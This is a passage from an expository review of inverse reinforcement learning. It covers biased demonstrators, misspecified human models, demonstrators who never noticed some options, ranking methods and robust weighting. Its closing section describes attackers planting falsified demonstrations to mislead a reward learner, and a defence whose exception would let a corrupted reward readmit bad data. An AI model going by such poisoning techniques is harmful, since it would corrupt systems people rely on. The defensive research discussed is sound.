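- a naive hyperbolic discounter and a sophisticated one
- a short-sighted planner that saw only nearby rewards
- an overconfident planner that underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and an underconfident one that overestimated it

The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise added.

For each kind, the learner received 7,000 policies with their rewards and 1,000 without. It first trained a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning method, to predict what the demonstrator would do given a maze and its rewards. It then froze the network and, for each remaining maze, adjusted the rewards until the prediction matched the demonstrator's policy. Shah and colleagues scored the inferred rewards by planning optimally with them and measuring how much of the highest possible true reward the plans earned.

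They compared this method with several others. Two trained the same kind of network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational behaviour, which amounts to assuming that people behave that way. Another, which used no known rewards, started with a network trained on optimal behaviour and then adjusted the network and the rewards together. The last replaced the network with an exact planner designed for an optimal demonstrator. The averages over each group of six demonstrators are as follows.

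| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network assuming optimal choices | 87% | 47% |
| Network assuming Boltzmann choices | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network adjusted from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner assuming optimal choices | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner gave the best results overall, at 89.5 percent across all twelve demonstrators. With noise-free demonstrators, though, it did no better than a network that assumed optimal choices, and an exact planner that ignored every bias beat both. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is small compared with the loss from using an approximate planner. This conclusion fits the noise-free results better than the noisy ones, where the exact planner did badly because it made no allowance for noise. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner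 that assumed the right amount of noise.

The task may also have made biases look less harmful than they are. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, even if she takes an odd route, and that a learner can then get nearly all the available reward by going there and staying.

Another result shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the learner adjusted the network and the rewards together without the near-optimal start, it became the best predictor of an optimal demonstrator's actions in mazes with new walls, getting 72 percent right, compared with 62 percent for the network trained on known rewards. Although the network and the inferred rewards predicted behaviour well together, an agent that tried to maximise those rewards earned only 2.6 percent of the highest possible reward. Designers who checked only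 predictive accuracy would have picked a learner that was worse at inferring rewards.

All these demonstrators were programs, and each had the same bias in every maze. Shah and colleagues consider constant bias a very strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The flat's owner could play a tidying game with an agreed score, so that the robot knew the reward and could learn her biases from how she played. But if she played on a Sunday morning, the robot would learn little about her biases after work.

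### Learning rewards directly from behaviour

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, also use tasks with known rewards but leave out the planner. They train a network to predict a state's reward from the state and a few recordings of somebody's behaviour. One part of the network condenses the recordings into a description of the task, and the other combines this description with the state. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards.

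The network can learn from behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task. If people in the training data point at the sink when they want clean plates, it can learn what pointing means. The states with known rewards don't have to appear in the recordings, and Schwarzer and colleagues recommend choosing them to cover the places where the agent will later train. If the training tasks include rewards for bathrooms, the network has some basis for predicting the reward in the bathroom that nobody entered while cleaning.

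The method is provably asymptotically Bayes-optimal under standard assumptions, which means that with enough training data, its predictions become as accurate on average as the recorded behaviour allows. With squared error, the best prediction for a given behaviour is the average true reward over all the tasks in which people behave that way. Suppose 80 percent of people who leave their plates on weekdays value clean plates at 1, and the rest value them at 0. The network's prediction then approaches 0.8 for everyone who behaves like this, including those who don't care. More training data of the same kind would not separate the two groups, but recordings of behaviour that differs between them would.

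The guarantee also requires the same kind of human behaviour in training and in use. The designers don't have to know what that behaviour is, but if the network is trained on rested people and then used with a tired one, the guarantee no longer applies.

The method came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They report that it inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The method performed strongly both at reaching a target and at picking up and placing an object, although the second task needed an exceptionally accurate reward and more data.

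For an agent with a corrupted reward, the method's main weakness is that it depends on the source of the known rewards. If the broken sensor in the shower supplies them, the network will learn to predict the sensor's false readings. The method could protect against a faulty sensor only if people provided the rewards or engineers checked them.

### Inferring beliefs along with preferences

Some behaviour that looks like a strange preference comes from a false belief. Suppose a robot's owner always washes one pan by hand. If she likes doing it, the robot should leave the pan to her. If she wrongly believes that the dishwasher would ruin the pan, the robot could put it in the dishwasher or tell her that the pan is dishwasher-safe.

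Economists have studied this problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares their methods with IRL. The review gives an example with three rooms and two actions in each, where a policy supplies only 3 independent numbers, one probability for each room. The person's discount factor, 3 relative rewards and 18 beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to each room make 22 unknowns. Some of the beliefs are redundant because probabilities must add up to 1, but the policy still can't determine the remaining unknowns.

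Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions implicitly make the same assumption. In the pan example, the learner would assume that the owner knows the dishwasher is safe, and would have to conclude that she likes washing by hand.

When the reward is known, researchers can instead infer people's beliefs from their choices. The review cites a 2025 study of professional tennis in which Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong assumed that a server wants only to win the game. This let them infer how each server believes the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. They argue that the players' suboptimal choices come from distorted beliefs. In the flat, nobody can assume the owner's reward so easily, because the robot has to learn what she wants.

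Other methods infer a person's reward and errors together by restricting what each can be. Models from cognitive science assume that a person plans well from beliefs that may be false. Rational inattention models assume that attention takes effort, and they estimate how much along with the reward. Under these models, an owner who overlooks a dirty glass may still care about it, but not enough to inspect every shelf.

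Such restrictions serve as normative assumptions, and data can only partly test them. According to the review, relatively little work so far has addressed how to infer the rewards of people with limited reasoning ability, or how to tell whether their poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A bias that the learner understands can make a person's behaviour more informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

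Suppose a person can go for a reward worth 4, go for a reward worth 1, or walk away, which is worth 0. Going for either reward carries a 50 percent risk of a fall worth −10. Going for the larger reward is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average, and going for the smaller one is worth −4.5, so a rational person walks away. An optimist who puts the risk at 10 percent values going for the larger reward at 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 and the smaller at −0.1, so she goes for the larger.

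The same effect appears when both people make random errors. If they follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, the optimist goes for the larger reward 99 percent of the time, so a single observation is nearly enough to learn what the optimist prefers. A person with accurate beliefs goes for it about once in 400 attempts, so a learner might wait a long time to find out what she prefers.

The optimist's bias helps because it makes her actions depend more on her reward, but other biases do the opposite. A short-sighted person who never notices a distant reward behaves the same way whatever it is worth.

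Shah and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their network trained on known rewards scored lowest with the noisy overconfident demonstrator (79 percent) and next lowest with the short-sighted one without noise (81 percent). Adding Boltzmann noise raised its score for five of the six planners, including from 81 to 96 percent for the short-sighted one. This is probably because mistakes are informative, as they were for the Boltzmann-rational owner with the two buttons.

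The learner gains from a bias only if its model of the human includes that bias. If the model treats the optimist as rational and aware of the true risk, the learner must infer from her walk towards the hole that the reward is above 10, when it is really 4.

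## How far a wrong model of the human distorts the inferred reward

Some errors in a human model change only how confident the learner is, while others reverse the inferred reward completely.

Suppose the person with the joystick steers the robot to the kitchen seven times and to the shower three times. Under the same two hypotheses as before, each kitchen choice multiplies the odds in favour of the kitchen by e^β and each shower choice divides them by e^β, so the ten choices give odds of e^(4β). These odds are about 2,981 to 1 if β is 2, but only 2.7 to 1 if β is 0.25.

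Both learners favour the kitchen, so β affects only their confidence, which matters when they must also weigh a sensor reading. The faulty reading in the earlier example favoured the shower by 100 to 1, so the first learner would overrule it and the second would not. The β that best matches a kitchen rate of 70 percent is log(7/3), or about 0.85, which gives odds of about 30 to 1 for the kitchen, too low to overrule the reading. The first learner therefore reaches the right answer only because it overestimates how reliably her choices reflect her preferences.

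Now suppose she wants the kitchen but has the two doors confused, so she sends the robot to the shower whenever she means to send it to the kitchen. If seven of ten trips end in the shower, a learner that assumes she knows the doors gets the same odds as before, but in favour of the shower. With a lower β, the learner still becomes more certain of the wrong room as it sees more trips, but more slowly. After 100 trips, 70 of them to the shower, the learner with β at 0.25 has odds of e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the shower.

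### Which errors a human model tolerates

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed human model and the person's actual behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) sets out a way to determine which mismatches are harmless. Their 2024 paper on partial identifiability gives the fullest version of the results.

They treat a human model as a planner, f, while the person really follows some other planner, g. If her true reward is R, the learner observes the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R_H that would produce the same policy under its own model, so that f(R_H) = g(R). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R_H is equivalent to R. (Two further conditions exclude awkward cases. The model must be able to produce any policy that g produces, and it must lead to an equivalent reward when it is correct.)

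Two rewards are equivalent in a strict sense if they rank all policies in the same order, and in a lenient sense if they have the same optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model, with any assumed β above zero, is robust under the strict standard if and only if the person is also Boltzmann-rational, with a different β. Her β may depend on her reward function.

The proof relies on another of their theorems. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant can turn one into the other. If the model is robust, R_H must therefore be R after some combination of these changes. Shaping and redistribution have no effect on a Boltzmann-rational policy, so the person's policy must be the one the model would produce for cR, where c is the positive constant. Multiplying a reward by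 c multiplies every Q-value by c, and exp(β × cQ) equals exp(cβ × Q). The person is therefore Boltzmann-rational with parameter cβ.

If the learner assumes that β is 2 and it is really 1, the inferred reward is half its true size, but the rankings stay the same. The smaller size could still cause trouble if designers added the inferred reward to another reward whose scale is fixed.

The theorem assumes that β is the same in every state. Suppose scrubbing the pans is worth 1 more to the owner than leaving them, and wiping the hob is worth 2 more. She does the pans in the morning, when her β is 2, and the hob late at night, when it is 0.5. If each choice affects only its own job, her log-odds of doing the work are 2 for the pans and 1 for the hob. A learner that assumes a β of 2 throughout will infer that the pans are worth 1 and the hob 0.5. A robot with time for only one job would choose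 the pans, although she cares twice as much about the hob.

If the robot had time for both, it would still do both. The lenient standard allows this kind of error, and the Boltzmann model meets that standard for any person who is most likely to take the best action in every state and has some chance of taking each of the others. The owner who usually leaves her plates on weekdays because she is tired does not satisfy this condition, since her most likely action is not her best one.

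| Human model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any, if the best action is always the likeliest and no action is impossible |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | No simple description |

If the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, no error in the model of her behaviour is safe. Her policy shows only which actions are best, so any change in the policy changes the inferred reward. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices also depend on the scale of her reward. Scale does not affect how policies are ranked, so an error that affects only the scale does no harm.

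### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

A learner must also assume a discount factor and transition probabilities to model the person's planning. Skalse and Abate show that all three models in the table fail both standards if either assumption is even slightly wrong, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next. The confused doors are an extreme case of wrong dynamics, because the learner's map of the flat differs from the person's mental map.

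They prove that even a tiny mismatch in the discount factor or the dynamics can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the difference between two rewards as a STARC distance, which ranges from 0 for rewards that rank all policies identically to 1 for a reward and its exact opposite. If the distance is small, an agent that optimises one reward cannot lose much on the other. However small the mismatch, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

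If a person with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a bonus of 9,000 for entering the pantry and a penalty of 10,000 for going on to the kitchen one step later, the two cancel out. She behaves exactly like an otherwise identical person whose reward includes neither, so a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 will infer the same reward for both. But at 0.89, the first person's reward makes the detour worth an extra 9,000 − 8,900 = 100, while the second person's does not. The inferred reward must therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

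The general proof relies on two rewards that produce the same behaviour but are as much as 1 apart, so any inferred reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

Slightly mispredicting the person's policy can also reverse the inferred reward. With β at 2, a person chooses the kitchen 50.05 percent of the time if it is worth 0.001 more to her than the shower, and 49.95 percent of the time if it is worth 0.001 less. An error of a tenth of a percentage point could therefore reverse the inferred preference. This case is not very worrying, because she hardly cares which room the robot enters. Skalse and Abate note that their proof uses only rewards close to zero, which a designer could exclude.

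### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also begin with a bad case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the error in a human model by its KL divergence from the person's behaviour, which is the average, over the actions she takes, of log(her probability of the action / the model's probability of it). The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right.

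In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, such as a setting on a dial. Her reward has one unknown parameter, θ, also between 0 and 1. The higher θ is, the higher the settings she likes. The learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, and she very nearly is, except that when θ is below 0.001, the probability density in a tiny interval near the top of the dial is a billion times what the model predicts. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, she still has less than one chance in a thousand of picking a setting inside it, so the KL divergence is tiny. But if the only recorded choice falls in that interval, the learner infers that θ is close to 1, when a θ close to 0 best fits the way she really chooses.

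Their theorem generalizes this. For any environment with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recordings, there is a demonstrator whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. Such a demonstrator exists however closely they are required to match the model in every state and under every reward.

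Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, and their reasons are convincing. The case requires the person's quirk to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. It also allows the recordings to be atypical of her, whereas a few thousand of her ordinary choices would include hardly any from the interval and would point to a low θ.

Their positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. An action that has started to become less likely as the parameter rises can then never become more likely again. Under this condition,

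expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

where the KL divergence is an average over the states that the person visits. The idea is that the learner picks the reward that best fits her actions, so the true reward may fit worse. But no reward can make the model predict her actions better, on average, than her own probabilities do, so the true reward's disadvantage is at most the KL divergence. Since the curve bends by at least c, a reward far from the best-fitting one would have a larger disadvantage than that.

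In the joystick example, let θ be how much more the kitchen is worth than the shower, between −1 and 1. Suppose the true θ is 1 and the person's β is 1, but the learner assumes β is 2. She chooses the kitchen 73 percent of the time, whereas the learner's model would predict 88 percent from the true reward, giving a KL divergence of 0.083. Here c is about 0.197, so the squared error is at most 0.84 and the error at most 0.92. The learner infers a θ of 0.5, so the actual error is 0.5.

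The example of the confused doors also satisfies the condition, but the bound is useless there. If the person's β is 2, as the learner assumes, the KL divergence is 1.52 and the bound on the squared error is 7.25, which is above the largest possible squared error of 4. The learner makes that largest error by inferring −1.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or in the dynamics. These limits are loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.89, the limit is about 3.6, more than twice the divergence that the confused doors cause. The result is useful evidence that the error shrinks as the model improves, but a designer could not use it to calculate a safety margin.

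The first of two tests of this relationship used three 8-by-4 grids. The agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava squares to avoid and a 30 percent chance of moving in the wrong direction. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal, for which it tried 64 values between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and so favoured the goal too much. Others discounted the future too heavily and favoured the waypoint. In each grid, the error in the goal's inferred value was small whenever the KL divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

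The second setting was Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner tried 32 values for the pad's horizontal position and had to infer the right one from samples of 10,000 observations. The results were similar for demonstrators who misjudged the engines' power and for those who had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumes good play would infer that the pad was closer to the middle than it was. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the human model, the error in the pad's inferred position fell steadily. They saw no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake.

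This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten players together and treated it as the "true" human. They made each improved model by blending near-optimal play with that same policy. A designer improving a human model in practice doesn't have the true policy to blend in, and may correct one bias while leaving a worse one in place.

### Why the two analyses disagree

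The two sets of results seem to contradict each other about the discount factor. Hong and colleagues find that a small mistake in it causes a small error in the inferred reward, while Skalse and Abate find that it can cause a huge one. Most of the difference comes from which rewards they allow. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including the one with swings of thousands in the pantry. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward, and in their experiments only one number is unknown. A learner restricted to rewards made up of a goal, a waypoint and some lava cannot infer one full of hidden bonuses and penalties.

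Designers should take the negative results more seriously the more freedom the learner has in choosing a reward. A weighted sum of a few well-chosen features is closer to the rewards in Hong and colleagues' experiments, while a neural network that scores every state and action is closer to the setting of Skalse and Abate's theorems.

Skalse and Abate argue that information about the true reward would not solve the problem by itself, because every reward function has counterparts that produce the same behaviour. They also argue that a learner's built-in preference for some rewards over others would make little difference. They expect most of their results to hold even if designers restrict both the true reward and the rewards the learner considers. However, a family of rewards with only one unknown number seems narrow enough to be an exception.

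They also object to Hong and colleagues measuring error as distance in parameter space. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far but changes no decision, while a very small reward and its exact opposite are close together but rank options in opposite orders. They call log-concavity an opaque condition that may not hold in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues themselves give a counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid, where moving up is best if the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relied on the bound when the condition failed could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

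An agent can behave badly even if the error in its inferred reward is small. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between rewards rather than the resulting agent's performance, because in some environments a small difference between two rewards leads to a large difference in performance. Nobody can bound that performance without knowing something about the environment where the agent will work.

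Some simulations suggest that the default model can seriously distort the inferred reward when biases are larger. *Human irrationality* compared a learner that knew each demonstrator's bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a β of 10. In randomly generated environments and a driving task, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than any difference between one bias and another. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because she cannot see the one at the top. The default learner concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, although her walk contains no information about the top one.

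### Options the person never noticed

The short-sighted walker chose the best of the options she could see. A learner that assumes she could see more is wrong about the options she chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. According to Skalse and Abate, the study found that the consequences of such errors can be catastrophic.

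Suppose the owner scrubs the kitchen floor by hand because she hasn't noticed the steam mop her flatmate bought. Under one hypothesis she wants an easy job, so using the mop is worth 2, scrubbing 1 and leaving the floor dirty 0. Under the other she enjoys scrubbing, so scrubbing is worth 2 and using the mop 1. Let β be 2.

Suppose a woman has never seen the mop, so she chooses only between scrubbing the floor and leaving it. A learner that assumes she also considered mopping calculates that she would scrub 12 percent of the time if she wanted an easy job and 87 percent of the time if she enjoyed scrubbing. Each scrubbed floor multiplies the odds that she enjoys it by 7.4, and after five floors they are about 22,000 to 1. A learner that knew she had only two options would calculate 88 and 98 percent, and five scrubbed floors would give odds of only 1.7 to 1. The lower odds are about right,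 because her behaviour is weak evidence of whether she would use a mop she has never seen.

Her scrubbing also fails the lenient standard for the Boltzmann model. If she wants an easy job, her best action is to use the mop, which she does with probability zero.

The opposite mistake, leaving an option she considered off the learner's list, tends to do less harm. If she rejected that option, the learner learns nothing about it but can still compare the others correctly, because under the Boltzmann rule the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. The omission becomes a problem when she picks the missing option, because the learner then has to record her choice as something else or ignore it.

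An error about the human's options is hard to spot because the learner usually takes its list of options from the environment. For example, a robot that plans with a map of every door and cupboard in a flat will by default assume that the owner knows about all of them.

### What designers can check

The most obvious way to test a human model is to infer a reward from some of the recordings and check whether the model and reward together predict the rest. This can expose a bad fit. For example, if they predict that the owner will choose the kitchen 88 percent of the time and she chooses it 70 percent of the time, either β or the reward is wrong.

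A good fit is much weaker evidence. Skalse and Abate point out that the Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, if the learner is free to choose the reward. A learner with a flexible reward can therefore predict the behaviour of almost anyone, including people who are far from Boltzmann-rational. In the doors example, "she wants the shower and knows the doors" gives exactly the same probability to every future trip as "she wants the kitchen and has the doors confused", so no number of held-out trips can distinguish them. The same problem appeared in Shah and colleagues' maze experiments.

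The test is more informative if designers hold back a whole situation instead of a random sample of trips. For example, the two explanations predict different choices if somebody labels the doors. The test can rule out specific human models, but not every wrong one, because behaviour alone never determines the model.

Designers can infer the reward under several human models and compare the results. If a Boltzmann model, a short-sighted one and one with false beliefs all lead to a robot that cleans the kitchen, it matters less which of them is right. If they lead to different behaviour, the designers know they need to investigate which model is right. The comparison will not reveal an error that all the models share.

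Keeping several models also limits how confident the learner can become. Suppose it starts with a 1 percent probability that the person has the doors confused. After 100 trips, 70 of them to the shower, it will be about 99 percent sure that she prefers the shower, but further trips will not make it surer, because confusion would explain them equally well. Then somebody labels the doors, and she steers to the kitchen three times in a row. With β at 2, each choice divides the odds in favour of the shower by 7.4, so they fall from 99 to 1 to about 1 to 4, and the learner concludes that she probably prefers the kitchen. A learner that had never considered the confusion would have had odds of e^80 to 1 before the doors were labelled, and three kitchen choices would have made no noticeable difference.

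Skalse and Abate recommend examining any inferred reward carefully before using it. They also suggest combining IRL with other sources of data, and training agents with methods that allow for errors in the reward. For errors in the dynamics, they point to an algorithm that Viano and colleagues designed in 2021 to tolerate a mismatch between the learner's environment and the demonstrator's.

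## Poor, mixed and deliberately false demonstrations

Even a correct model of human behaviour leads to the wrong reward if the recordings are misleading. If the demonstrators have little skill, the inferred reward reflects their mistakes, much as it reflects the biases of competent people. If the recordings mix good and bad demonstrators, the reward is a compromise between them. If somebody plants false recordings, the reward reflects whatever that person wanted. And if the demonstrators are themselves pursuing a faulty metric, the reward reproduces that metric and, with it, the original corruption.

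### Demonstrators with little skill

Most IRL methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw because it ties the learner's performance to the demonstrator's. If the owner's flatmate washes six plates in the time it should take to wash ten, the learner looks for a reward under which washing six is nearly optimal.

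Kim and colleagues drop the assumption that any demonstrator is optimal. Instead, the designers declare a number ε for each demonstrator, which is the most that her average reward per step could fall short of the best possible. The learner then keeps every reward function that satisfies

best possible average − demonstrator's average ≤ ε

for all the demonstrators at once. Rewards are again at least zero and add up to 1, and the conditions are still linear.

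Suppose a demonstrator steers the robot to the kitchen on 90 percent of trips and to the shower on the rest, and the designers declare an ε of 0.1. If the shower were better by g, she would lose 0.9g on average, so g can be at most 0.11. If the kitchen is better by g, she loses only 0.1g, which never exceeds 0.1. The learner can therefore rule out a large preference for the shower, even though the demonstrations were not optimal.

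The guarantee depends on Kim and colleagues' assumption that no demonstrator is worse than declared under any of the rewards the learner is trying to recover. One of their theorems shows that, under any reward that remains in the set, the truly optimal behaviour falls short by at most the distance between it and the demonstrators' behaviour, plus ε. In the example, the person goes to the kitchen too rarely and to the shower too often, by 0.1 each, so the distance is 0.2. With ε at 0.1, the limit is 0.3, and the actual shortfall is 0.11.

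Another theorem applies even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. For every seriously wrong reward, it requires a demonstrator whose shortfall from optimal under some correct reward is already about as large as her declared ε allows. If her shortfall would be larger under the wrong reward, her constraint excludes that reward. Because an ε of 1 excludes no rewards, the declared values must be tight as well as honest.

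Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that teleport the agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew the right action at some portals and ignored any others. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. The optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.43 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with twenty, while for maximum entropy IRL it fell from 0.59 to 0.33. But the twentieth demonstrator knew every portal, so it was optimal. In a harder test, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The shortfall still fell from 0.39 to 0.04, while for maximum entropy IRL it barely fell, from 0.56 to 0.55.

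They also trained a language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five simulated demonstrators who each knew one of five tools. The model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing. All these demonstrators were programs with neatly separated gaps in their knowledge, and real people's gaps probably overlap more.

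The set can still contain a reward and its opposite. Suppose the owner washes up well but shrinks the laundry, and her flatmate does the reverse. With the same ε for both, a reward for doing both jobs badly fits their demonstrations as well as a reward for doing both properly. Kim and colleagues choose a reward from the set that puts the demonstrators as far as possible above a baseline policy known to be much worse. Here, a baseline that does both jobs badly would favour the reward for doing them properly. Random behaviour, which they suggest when no natural baseline is available, would not distinguish the two rewards, because it gets each job right half the time, as these two people do on average.

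Designers will often have to guess ε. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but that requires a reliable measure of performance, which designers with a corrupted reward may not have. If they tighten ε too far, they exclude the true reward without warning, because a constant reward satisfies every constraint and so the set of feasible rewards never becomes empty.

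### Learning from a ranking

Brown and colleagues had earlier found a way for a learner to do better than anyone it had watched. Their method, T-REX, needs somebody to rank the recordings from worst to best. A neural network then learns a reward for each state so that the better recordings have higher totals. The modelled probability that recording j ranks above recording i is

exp(total of j) / (exp(total of i) + exp(total of j))

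which is the Boltzmann rule applied to a choice between two recordings.

Suppose three recordings show the flatmate washing two, four and six plates, and the owner ranks them from worst to best in that order. A reward of 1 for each clean plate fits this ranking well, since it gives the six-plate recording an 88 percent chance of ranking above the four-plate one. A robot trained on this reward can earn more by washing more than six plates. The ranking shows the direction in which behaviour improves, and reinforcement learning continues in that direction. A ranking also rules out a reward that is always zero, because it would give every recording the same total.

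Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari games and on simulated robots that had to run forward. The robot recordings came from an agent at different stages of its training, and the learner was given only the poorer ones, in some tests just the worst nine. It trained on thousands of pairs of short clips, which let it learn from few recordings. The resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The method also worked when the ranking contained errors, and when it came only from watching a beginner improve over time.

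In the main robot tests, however, the ranking came from the true reward. If the shower robot ranked recordings by its own sensor, those with the most time in the shower would come first, and T-REX would extend that trend too. Even a correct ranking can fit the wrong reward. If the better washing-up recordings also used more water, a reward for running water would fit the ranking just as well as a reward for clean plates.

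Kim and colleagues give a small example in which every comparison is correct but the learned reward is wrong. One demonstrator always takes the best of three options, two nearly always take the middling one, and another takes the worst. The comparisons rank each of the first three demonstrators above the last, but none compares the best demonstrator with the middling ones. Because two comparisons favour the middling option and only one favours the best, the most likely reward under their scaling goes entirely to the middling option. Adding one direct comparison between the best and the middling would have made the best option rank first.

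### A few bad recordings among many

Suppose ten people each steer the robot once, seven to the kitchen and three to the shower. An ordinary maximum entropy learner treats the ten trips as the work of one inconsistent person, so the three shower trips narrow the gap between the rewards it infers for the kitchen and the shower.

A robust learner tries to identify which demonstrations to ignore. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to the number of demonstrations the designers think they can trust. For any set of weights, the learner finds the maximum entropy policy that matches the weighted features. It then picks the weights for which this entropy is lowest. Demonstrations that agree with one another leave little uncertainty about what to do, so they keep their weight,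 while those that contradict the rest lose it. The method outputs a policy, not a reward, though an IRL learner could in principle use the same weights.

If the designers trust seven of the ten trips, the seven kitchen trips have an entropy of zero. Replacing one of them with a shower trip raises the entropy to 0.41, so the learner ignores all three shower trips. But if there are seven bad trips to the shower and three good ones to the kitchen, the seven shower trips have an entropy of zero and the learner ignores the good trips. Trusting fewer trips does not solve this, because if the designers trust only three of the original ten, three shower trips have the same zero entropy as three kitchen trips.

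Bad recordings are much easier to remove if they differ from one another. If seven bad trips end in seven different rooms, any three of them have an entropy of log 3, or about 1.1. A learner that relies on three recordings will pick the three kitchen trips, although they are in the minority.

On a 5-by-5 grid with two correct recordings, Hussein and colleagues found that the method gave zero weight to both adversarial and random recordings. Its policies were 83 percent accurate with adversarial recordings, 92 percent with random ones and 100 percent when all the recordings were correct. It could detect random recordings even when they outnumbered the correct ones. In two standard control tasks, performance held steady as long as adversarial recordings were in the minority, but once they were in the majority, the method and all its competitors produced nearly random policies. According to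 Hussein and colleagues, an earlier Bayesian method could handle only up to 10 percent random noise.

Giving unreliable people a lower β means that it takes more of them to mislead the learner, but it doesn't prevent the failure. Suppose one person goes to the kitchen on 90 percent of trips and has a β of 2, while several others always go to the shower and have a β of 0.2 each. If everyone makes the same number of trips, a maximum entropy learner assigns the kitchen a higher reward when there are seven of the others, but assigns the shower a higher reward when there are nine. Kim and colleagues prove that, for any fixed values of β, enough bad demonstrators who agree can outweigh a good one.

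In their own method, people with a declared ε of 1 exclude no rewards, so a thousand of them who always choose the shower have no effect. A single wrong ε has more effect. If the designers gave one of these people an ε of 0.1, the kitchen could be at most 0.1 better than the shower, and the method would exclude a true reward of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the shower.

The overall share of bad recordings can also be misleading. Suppose only 5 recordings in 100 are bad, but all 5 include a visit to the bathroom and only 2 of the good ones do. Most of the evidence about the bathroom then comes from bad recordings.

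### Planted recordings

An attacker can mislead the learner by falsifying only part of a demonstration. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) therefore splits each demonstration into parts and compares them with the matching parts of a small set guaranteed to be clean. It measures how much the states and actions overlap and how far apart the two paths are. A classifier combines these measures to accept or reject each part, so the good parts of an altered demonstration can still be used.

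Dasgupta tested attacks on recordings of Lunar Lander. When the attacker altered 30 percent of the recordings, ordinary imitation learning did almost as well as before. With 60 or 90 percent altered, the median reward fell by 200 to 400 percent. Dasgupta reports that screening the recordings in parts kept the learner's performance from degrading.

The method makes an exception that would be dangerous for an agent with a corrupted reward. A new and better way of doing the task may look nothing like the clean recordings, so the method accepts a part the classifier rejected if the agent's own reward function scores it nearly as high as the clean ones, or higher. In the flat, the classifier might correctly reject a clip of someone standing in the shower, but the broken sensor scores the shower above the kitchen, so the exception would let the clip back in.

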